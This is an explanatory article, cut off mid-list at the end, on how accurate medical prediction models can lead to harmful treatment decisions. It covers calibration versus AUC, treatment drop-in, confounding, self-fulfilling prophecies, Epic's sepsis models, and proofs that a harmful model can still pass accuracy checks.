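# How accurate predictions can cause harm when people act on them

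## What does it mean for a prediction to be accurate?

A prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability of an outcome from a person's recorded characteristics. A typical medical model uses a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habit to estimate the probability of a heart attack or stroke within the next ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat. Acting on a prediction changes who gets treatment, and the treatment changes the outcomes. A model that predicted past outcomes well can therefore leave patients worse off than they were before anyone used it, although a more accurate model may also lead to better decisions.

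### From past records to a treatment rule

Researchers build a prediction model from the records of people whose outcomes they already know. In logistic regression, a long-established method, each characteristic has a weight, the weighted characteristics add up to a score, and a fixed curve turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × blood pressure + …))

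Fitting the model means finding the weights (the b's) that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Newer machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more complex function, but the aim is still to reproduce the recorded outcomes as closely as possible without merely memorising them. Researchers then check the model on people whose records were not used to fit it, preferably from another hospital or a later period. They can do all of this without knowing why a characteristic is associated with the outcome.

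Deployment begins when someone gives the predictions to the people who decide what to do, or builds them into the rules for deciding. The usual rule is a threshold. For example, doctors prescribe statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, to patients whose predicted risk is high. The current American guideline, from March 2026, recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable from 3% to just under 5% (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*).

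Other rules do the opposite and reserve treatment for people with a good outlook. Doctors may use such rules when a treatment is scarce, like ventilators in a pandemic, or hard on the patient. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, and therefore offers it only to those with the longest predicted survival. They also cite the real case of small-cell lung cancer, for which doctors have prognostic scores meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

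The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation at any probability of 10% or above accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, a threshold of p corresponds to (1 − p)/p needless treatments for each needed one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, which corresponds to nineteen needless operations for each needed one, to 40%, which corresponds to one and a half.

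### Ranking and calibration, in ten patients

"Accurate" can mean that a model ranks people correctly by risk, which statisticians call discrimination, or that its percentages are right, which they call calibration. Both can be computed for as few as ten patients. Suppose a model gave five patients a 20% risk of a heart attack and another five a 60% risk, and four of the ten went on to have one.

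| Predicted risk | Patients | Had a heart attack | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which many medical papers call the C statistic. It is the chance that someone who has the outcome gets a higher score than someone who does not, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 4 patients who had a heart attack with each of the 6 who did not gives 24 pairs. The heart-attack patient has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. The AUC is therefore (12 + 10/2)/24, or about 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

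Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Of the five patients at 20%, one had a heart attack, which is 20%; of the five at 60%, three did, which is 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated on these ten people. (With so few patients that would prove nothing in real life. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.)

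Halving every prediction, to 10% and 30%, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.71. But the predictions now add up to two heart attacks when four occurred, and a doctor who treats at 40% or above would treat none of these patients instead of five. Van Calster and Collins's group make the same point with ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but a doctor following the model would then decide against the larger operation even for a woman almost certain to have cancer.

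A model can also be calibrated but unable to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If it gives all ten patients a 40% risk, it is calibrated, since four in ten had a heart attack, but every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. Calibration concerns the average over everyone who receives the same number, so a group at "20%" may well contain some people whose risk is 5% and others whose risk is 35%. The strongest form of calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every possible combination of characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian.

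These differences greatly affect who gets treated. The same 2019 paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham score, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively. The Framingham version ranked patients slightly better but overestimated their risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham version would have selected 206.

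### Risk under which treatment?

If a model is calibrated, 10% of the people it gives a 10% probability have the outcome. Whether this holds depends on how those people are treated. Doctors were already treating some of the patients in the training data. The treatment policy behind the data is the rule or habit, written or not, that determined which patients got a treatment, and it affects every probability the model learns.

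Take patients of a single type, whose ten-year risk of a heart attack would be 12% without a statin and 8% with one. The treatment effect for this group is the difference, 4 percentage points. If half of them took a statin, and chance alone determined which half, the records show

(½ × 12%) + (½ × 8%) = 10%

and a well-fitted model will return 10%. This is the risk under current care: the risk a person faces if treated as similar people were treated in the training data. The 12% and the 8% are risks under a stated treatment. Had nine in ten of the patients taken the drug, the model would have returned 8.4%, with the patients and the drug exactly as before.

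A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the patient's risk without it (the 12%) and with it (the 8%), but the model supplies the 10%. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that anyone who uses a prediction model to decide which high-risk people to treat implicitly assumes that it gives their risk without treatment. That assumption is wrong when people in the training data began treatment after the prediction was made, which is called treatment drop-in. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, as a prominent example. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored statins begun later. If statins work, QRISK3's figures are lower than the risk without statins, and a doctor who takes them for that risk will treat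 too few people.

It is hard to say how large the gap can be, but a recent American study gives some idea. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 members of a Californian health plan for ten years. None were taking a statin at the start, but almost half filled at least one statin prescription during the study. The researchers compared the Pooled Cohort Equations, which American doctors had used for years, with PREVENT, the newer model that replaced them in the 2026 guideline. The two ranked patients equally well, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.723, but their calibration differed greatly. The table shows the patients whose risk each model put at between 7.5% and 10%.

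| Model | Average predicted risk, all patients | Observed, all patients | Observed, patients who took no statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |

Across all patients, treated and untreated, PREVENT's predictions were close to the true rate, while the older equations predicted nearly twice that rate. Among people who never took a statin, PREVENT predicted far too low a rate and the older equations were close. Lee and colleagues conclude that the older equations came nearer to the risk a patient would face without the drug, which is what a prescribing doctor needs to know.

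The 13.5% is an imperfect measure of that risk. The researchers grouped patients by whether they took a statin after the prediction. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year had at most two years to fill a first prescription, so early heart attacks are overrepresented in the no-statin group, which tends to raise the figure. Confounding, a misleading association that arises when the reasons for treatment also affect the outcome, may lower it. If doctors prescribed statins mostly to the patients who worried them, those left without the drug were healthier to begin with. The comparison also doesn't show that the new guideline treats too few people, because the thresholds fell along with the predictions. Lee and colleagues report that the earlier guideline recommended a statin at 7.5%, against 5% now. The comparison does show that two models can both be accurate about the same patients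 while predicting different kinds of risk, and that a threshold makes sense only for the kind of risk it was set for.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a weather service forecasts rain, people take umbrellas and it rains or stays dry regardless. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow from the historian Yuval Noah Harari a contrast between forecasts of this sort and forecasts that act on their own subject. Their example of the latter is a news report that oil will cost $20 more next week, which sends buyers into the market at once and moves the price. Most medical forecasts about the future resemble the oil report, since doctors make them in order to do something about the outcome. (A diagnostic model like ADNEX is closer to the rain forecast: the tumour is already malignant or benign when the model gives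 its estimate, and no choice of operation alters that.)

A prediction that makes its own outcome more likely when people act on it is self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with a bank run, in which a rumour of insolvency leads customers to withdraw their money until the bank fails. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital has few machines for ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and decides not to offer it to anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on past patients estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has also had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO, and dies. In the records this looks like a correct prediction, whether or not ECMO would have saved the patient.

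A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will probably suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling. The warning was useful, but it looks like a false alarm in the records.

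Self-fulfilling predictions can be beneficial and self-defeating ones harmful, although the two examples show the reverse. If doctors give a scarce and effective treatment to patients with a predicted survival of 80%, those patients become even more likely to survive, and the prediction has helped to fulfil itself to their benefit. If nurses check less often on a patient because a model predicts a low risk of deterioration, and the patient deteriorates unnoticed, the prediction has defeated itself and done harm.

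### Accuracy and benefit

The invented model gives 500 of a thousand patients a predicted heart attack risk of 20% and the other 500 a risk of 60%. Their records come from a hospital where nobody received a certain drug, and they contain 400 heart attacks, exactly as predicted. The hospital then starts giving the drug to patients with a predicted risk of 60%. The next thousand patients with the same mix of risks will have 300 heart attacks if the drug lowers that group's risk to 40%, but 450 if it raises it to 70%. In both cases, the model had an AUC of 0.71 and perfect calibration on the old records. Nobody could have told from those records whether the drug would help or harm, because no patient in them took it.

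The effect of the rule depends as much on what doctors did before as on what the drug does. Suppose that the drug works, and that it also lowers the risk of the other 500 patients from 20% to 10%. A second hospital, with the same kind of patients, has been giving the drug to everybody and sees 250 heart attacks per thousand patients. When it adopts the same model and rule, it stops treating the patients whose untreated risk is 20%, and heart attacks rise to 300 per thousand. The same rule that prevented 100 heart attacks in the first hospital therefore leads to 50 more in the second.

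Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcomes are worse under the treatment policy that follows from using the model than they would have been under the previous policy. The definition applies to each group separately because the average outcome can improve while some groups do worse. Accuracy describes how well a model's predictions fit a set of data. Van Calster and colleagues accordingly warn developers in their 2024 guidance against citing good discrimination and calibration as grounds for using a model in practice.

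## How can an accurate prediction lead to the wrong treatment?

A doctor can choose the wrong treatment by mistaking a model's prediction for the patient's risk if treated or if untreated, even if all the model's predictions fit the data. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such misreadings "causal blind spots". They attribute them to developers ignoring the treatment that the model is meant to guide, including it as a predictor, or using data only from patients who did (or did not) receive it. A doctor can also choose badly by assuming that a high-risk patient will benefit greatly from treatment, by relying on a model whose predictions mostly reflect what staff already suspect, or by using a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

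### Low risk because of treatment

In the 1990s, an American research project looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their main measure, which suited the project's aim, was how many patients died among those a model ranked as safest. For nearly every model, at most two of the roughly 435 patients in the safest tenth died. In the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% died for every model.

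But these were all hospital patients, and the question was who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal data would have come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they ruled out such a trial as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

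The assumption can fail for patients with asthma. One of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules, and on one dataset it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk of dying was much higher than other people's.

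Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia kills 6% of asthma patients in intensive care but would kill 25% of them at home. Suppose also that it kills 11% of other patients on an ordinary ward but would kill 14% of them at home. A model that ignores treatment would correctly predict a 6% risk of death for the asthma patients and 11% for the others. If the hospital has to send 100 people home and picks those with the lowest predicted risk, it sends asthma patients, and 19 more of them die than if they had stayed. Sending home 100 of the other patients would have led to 3 more deaths.

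The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to try on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns about other groups (such as pregnant women, if hospitals treated them aggressively too) and that nobody could inspect it to find out. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

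Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 patients with a newer type of model, which has a separate curve for nearly every characteristic so that a doctor can check each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana's group suspect that these patients, too, received care earlier and more aggressively.

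The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pattern, because the paper gives no figures on how the asthma patients were treated. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma with milder pneumonia than they required for other patients, which alone would make asthma look safe in hospital records. Under either explanation, a low death rate in hospital is a poor guide to the risk at home. Changing the asthma weight by hand removes a dangerous recommendation, but estimating the risk at home requires data on people treated there, which Cooper and colleagues planned to use next.

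Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, which is what the model estimates.

Van Geloven and colleagues see a similar weakness in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. A patient's score may be low because similar patients went on to take statins.

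This can even rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose again that a group of patients has a ten-year risk of 12% without a statin and 8% with one, and that nine in ten get the drug because their doctors watch them closely. The model predicts a risk of 8.4% for this group. A second group has a 9% risk without a statin and never receives one, so the model predicts 9%. The second group now ranks above the first, although its risk without the drug is lower. If a practice gave statins only to people with a predicted risk above 8.5%, the first group would lose the drug and its risk would rise from 8.4% to 12%.

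### Treatment as a predictor

Developers may try to avoid this problem by including whether each patient was on treatment as an input to the model. PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the primary care records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, has a yes-or-no input for blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes the medication. Her predicted risk was 15%. When they changed only the medication input to "no", it fell to 11%.

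The two figures describe different groups of women, and neither predicts what would happen to this woman if she stopped her blood pressure tablets. Concluding from them that she should stop would therefore be a mistake. Doctors prescribe these tablets to people with hypertension. PREDICT has no entry for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, so being on medication partly stands in for that diagnosis. This is an example of confounding, because the reason for the treatment also raises the risk.

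Suppose that women with her age, smoking habit and blood pressure fall into two groups. Those with long-standing hypertension all take tablets, which lower their risk from 20% to 15%. Those who have never had hypertension take no tablets and have an 11% risk. A model that can tell the groups apart only by whether they take tablets predicts 15% for women who do and 11% for women who don't, and both predictions are perfectly calibrated. Comparing them makes the tablets appear to raise risk by 4 percentage points, when they actually lower it by 5 in the women who take them. If a woman taking them stopped, her risk would rise to 20%, but no amount of similar data would reveal this, because every woman in her group takes the tablets.

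The blood pressure entry is also a problem, because the woman's reading of 120 is her pressure on medication. Her pressure would probably rise if she stopped taking it, but changing only the medication entry describes someone whose pressure is 120 without tablets. The blood pressure entry therefore already reflects some of the drug's benefit.

Statisticians use the term "mediator" for a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Williamson and colleagues had analysed the primary care records of more than 17 million British adults. In their model, smokers had a lower rate of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally diseased. That comparison leaves out much of the harm that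 smoking does. Williamson's group warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking protected people, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its policies for shielding those at high risk.

### Data from treated patients only

Fitting the model only to untreated people, to estimate the risk without treatment, would not have helped the woman in the PREDICT example. Most people in the data who take no blood pressure medication never needed it, so a model fitted to them would again estimate her risk at around 11%.

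Fitting a model only to treated people is common in research on ECMO, the scarce heart and lung support, and causes the corresponding problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a systematic review of models that predict how ECMO patients will fare. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to inform the decision to start it in new patients.

Suppose such a model predicts a 60% risk of death on ECMO. If the patient's risk without ECMO is 95%, that is a strong reason to start it. If the risk without it is 55%, ECMO would increase the risk. The model can't distinguish the two cases because everyone in its data received ECMO. Even the 60% is doubtful for a new patient. Intensive care doctors offer ECMO to people they think can withstand it, and they judge this partly by things the records don't capture. A patient they would previously have turned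 down may do worse than the model predicts, because it was built only on patients they selected.

A single predicted risk can sometimes be enough to decide against a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that a doctor may reasonably withhold treatment if the patient's outlook would be poor even with it, or if the risk without it is low. But the prediction must be accurate for patients whose treatment is still undecided, and a model built only on people who were chosen for treatment may not be. The same doubt applies to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. It was suggested as an aid in deciding whether to operate, although its developers had data only on people who had had surgery.

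The way patients are selected for a dataset can mislead even if it has nothing to do with who got treatment. Several models built on heart patients predict lower death rates for obese patients than for others. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that this is because obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so a heart patient who is not obese is more likely to have become ill for some other reason, such as a genetic defect, which may be more dangerous. Among people who already have heart disease, obesity is then a sign that the more dangerous cause is absent. Gaining weight might lower a thin patient's predicted risk, but it would not remove a genetic defect.

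### High risk and high benefit

Even if a model avoids all these errors and correctly predicts each patient's risk if untreated, a doctor who uses it may still treat the wrong people. The table gives an example with an invented drug and three groups of 100 patients.

| Group | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Deaths prevented by treating all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60% | 57% | 3 |
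| Middle | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Lowest risk | 10% | 6% | 4 |

If a hospital has enough of the drug for 100 people, giving it to the patients at highest risk prevents 3 deaths, while giving it to those it would help most prevents 12. Even the lowest-risk patients benefit more than the highest-risk patients, who may be too ill for the drug to help much. The model ranks patients perfectly by risk, but to prevent more deaths, the hospital needs to rank them by how much the drug would help.

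There is still a reasonable argument for choosing whom to treat by risk. If a drug removes the same share of everybody's risk, say a quarter, the three groups gain 15, 7.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and those at highest risk benefit most. Rules that reserve a drug for high-risk patients often depend on something like this. Whether it is true depends on the drug, not on the accuracy of the model. A high untreated risk shows only that there is room for benefit, but a low one is a good reason to hold back treatment, because nobody can gain more than the risk they started with. A patient with a 2% risk of death without treatment can gain at most 2 percentage points.

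Cancer doctors may prescribe chemotherapy only to patients with a high predicted risk of recurrence. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) give this as a typical rule in *From algorithms to action*. They point out that the trials behind such treatments estimate an average effect, although a treatment may work better for some patients than for others. Estimating effects for narrower groups, defined by patient and tumour characteristics, would need far more patients than trials can recruit.

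The reverse mistake is to assume that patients with a poor outlook have little to gain from treatment. A high EuroSCORE means a high risk of dying after heart surgery, but the same patient's risk without surgery may be higher still. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the fast-growing lung tumours that shorten survival most are also more susceptible to radiotherapy.

Risk under current care is an even less reliable guide to the benefit of treatment than untreated risk. Some patients have a high risk under current care because similar patients were not treated, and treatment may help them a great deal. Others have a high risk even though similar patients received every available treatment, so the doctor would need a new, more aggressive one. Van Geloven and colleagues observe that the model does not predict outcomes under that new treatment, so the doctor does not know whether it would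 help or by how much. They add that "current care" is often so poorly defined that it is hard to say what a more aggressive option would be.

### Accuracy borrowed from the staff

Hospital records reflect what doctors and nurses were thinking as well as how ill the patient was. In the pneumonia data, for example, many patients had no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, and the database stored both missing and normal values as zero. Caruana and colleagues found that their model gave these patients a lower risk, and they infer that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. The model had, in effect, used the doctors' impression of the patient. This is useful for ranking past patients in research, but it is of little help to a doctor who has not yet formed an impression.

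Information of this kind can account for much of a model's accuracy. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models given only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

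The problem matters most for sepsis, where a warning is useful only if it comes before staff have noticed the condition. Epic, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its predictors included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already think have an infection. Researchers usually test such models on predictions made before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that doctors may well suspect and treat sepsis before then.

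Kamran's group therefore compared two ways of testing Epic's first model at a single medical centre. When they included all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the AUC was 0.62. When they excluded every prediction made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. According to a 2 Minute Medicine summary (2024), signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, and performance dropped most when the researchers used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

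Yang and colleagues warn against treating the difference between 0.62 and 0.47 as the part of the accuracy that came from the staff. Excluding the later predictions also changes which patients and moments are compared and how common sepsis is among them, and an earlier prediction may be harder for any model. The 0.47 does show that, at this hospital, the model was no use for finding patients before anyone had begun to treat them.

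*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also reports late warnings, in a study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the warnings came no earlier than the onset of sepsis. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of cases.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They assumed that clinicians had recognised sepsis when they first ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is). The table compares the model's AUC before the formal criteria were met with its AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis. The last column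 gives the model's median lead time over clinicians in the cases it caught.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians' recognition | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

These small drops are good evidence that a sepsis model need not depend heavily on what the staff have already done, though they probably make this model look somewhat better than it is. Clinicians were receiving its alerts during the study, so some of the orders counted as signs that they had recognized sepsis may have been responses to an alert. In those cases, the model's prediction necessarily came first. A doctor may also worry about a patient for some time before ordering anything, so an order is a late sign of suspicion. The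 alerts were also often wrong. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, while 731 hospitals were using the new version.

The formal definition of sepsis may be too late a target for prediction. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many developers use to train their models. A model could correctly predict that moment several hours ahead, and its alert could still come after such a doctor would have started treatment.

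Borrowed accuracy leads to bad treatment mainly through false reassurance. When nobody has suspected the condition, the patient's record has no cultures, lactate test or antibiotics, so a model that depends on these will give a low score. If a nurse takes the low score as a reason to wait, treatment is delayed in the situation the hospital bought the model for. The usual check for data leakage, which looks for information from after the moment of prediction, won't find this fault because, as Yang and colleagues stress, the orders really were in the record when the model made its prediction. But such orders are missing in the cases where the hospital needs the model's help.

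### The wrong outcome

A model can also accurately predict something other than what its users care about. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known case, an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm's developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained it to predict future health care costs. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care. Correct predictions of low cost therefore made them seem less ill than they were, and the algorithm identified too few of them for extra help. Better cost predictions would not have solved this, because the lower costs were real.

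## Why can a harmful model still pass accuracy checks?

A hospital that has started using a prediction model can keep measuring its accuracy on new patients. In their 2025 paper on self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that leads to worse treatment can still do well on these checks, so a steady AUC doesn't show that all is well. The AUC can even rise because patients are doing worse, or fall because they are doing better.

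### Two groups and one treatment

The proof uses nearly the simplest case in which a model can change anything. Patients differ in one recorded feature, X, with two possible values, such as a slow-growing or fast-growing tumour. Doctors either give a treatment or don't, and the outcome Y either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). The outcome may be good, like surviving for six months, or bad, like a heart attack. Patients with X = x have probability p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) of the outcome with treatment and p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) without it.

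Before it has a model, the hospital ignores the feature and treats either everyone (π₀ = 1) or no one (π₀ = 0). Researchers then fit a model f to the hospital's records and choose a threshold λ. Under the new policy, π_f, doctors treat patients whose predicted probability f(x) is above λ. The threshold lies between the predictions for the two groups, so doctors now treat only one group. Since they used to treat both or neither, treatment changes for exactly one group.

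When the outcome is a good one, harm to a group means that

p_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < p₀(Y = 1 | X = x)

where the subscripts f and 0 stand for the new and old policies. For a bad outcome the inequality is reversed. Because the other group's treatment stays the same, a model that harms one group also makes the average outcome worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before (AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)). This definition concerns how well the model ranks patients, whereas the ordinary meaning concerns whether a particular prediction comes true. A model also meets the definition if its AUC doesn't change, for instance because doctors withheld a treatment that would have made no difference. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "operative" if it changes only how its outcome comes about.

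### Fewer survivors and a higher AUC

In the paper's main example, the imaginary medical centre offers radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but radiotherapy works better on those tumours.

As an invented example, suppose the centre has 200 patients. Of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model learned a survival probability of 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The centre now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours.

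| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |

The AUC is easy to work out here. When a model gives only two different scores, counting pairs of patients comes to the same thing as

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

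Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who got the higher score, and specificity is the share of people without it who got the lower score. The AUC here is the average of the two. Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 people who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 people who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was about 0.71.

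The new policy causes 20 deaths, and the AUC rose because of them. With radiotherapy, these 20 patients would have survived despite their low scores, and each survival would have lowered the AUC. They died without it, which was consistent with their low scores.

Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, describes a less drastic case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital uses a model to predict recovery after knee replacement. Intensive rehabilitation is expensive, so the hospital reserves it mainly for patients predicted to recover best. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

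### A useful model that seems to fail

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients, none of whom takes a certain drug. A model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a heart attack for 100 of them and a 20% risk for the other 100. The clinic starts giving the drug to the first group, which halves their risk.

| Policy | Heart attacks, higher-risk group | Heart attacks, lower-risk group | All heart attacks | AUC |
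|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 | 0.62 |
| Treat the higher-risk group | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 | 0.50 |

The model has helped to prevent 20 heart attacks, but its AUC is now no better than chance. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, warns in the same collection of comments that a hospital might withdraw a model because its AUC has fallen. If that happened and the clinic went back to treating no one, those 20 heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

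The model still predicts risk without the drug as well as it did before. If the clinic had randomly chosen some patients to go without the drug, the AUC among them would still be about 0.62. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) recommends using the control groups of randomised trials for this kind of test, and proposes a way to reweight the data on treated patients so that researchers can use them too. This test can show that a model still predicts risk without treatment, but not that using the model benefits anyone.

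Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a benefit of this kind might explain some disappointing results, such as those Andrew Wong's group published in 2021 for Epic's first sepsis model, but they don't show that it does. Those results have a simpler explanation, because Kamran's group found that the model ranked patients no better than chance even before treatment began.

### Which way the AUC moves, and who is worse off

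The paper's Proposition 5 gives conditions that determine whether the AUC rises or falls. It assumes that the outcome is possible but not certain in each group.

- If p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) ≥ p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) in both groups, so that treatment never makes the outcome less likely, the AUC stays the same or rises.
- If p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) < p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) in both groups, so that treatment always makes the outcome less likely, the AUC falls.

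This follows from the rule that doctors treat the group with the higher predicted probability. Suppose treatment makes the outcome more likely. If the hospital used to treat no one, the outcome becomes more common in the higher group. If it used to treat everyone, the outcome becomes less common in the lower group. Either way, the gap between the groups widens, and when only one group changes, a wider gap means a higher AUC. A treatment that makes the outcome less likely narrows the gap in both situations. This holds whether the model's AUC was good or poor to begin with.

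Proposition 7 states who is worse off. When the outcome is a good one, the model harms the group with X = x in exactly two situations:

- π₀(x) = 1, π_f(x) = 0 and p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) > p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x): the group loses a treatment that helped it.
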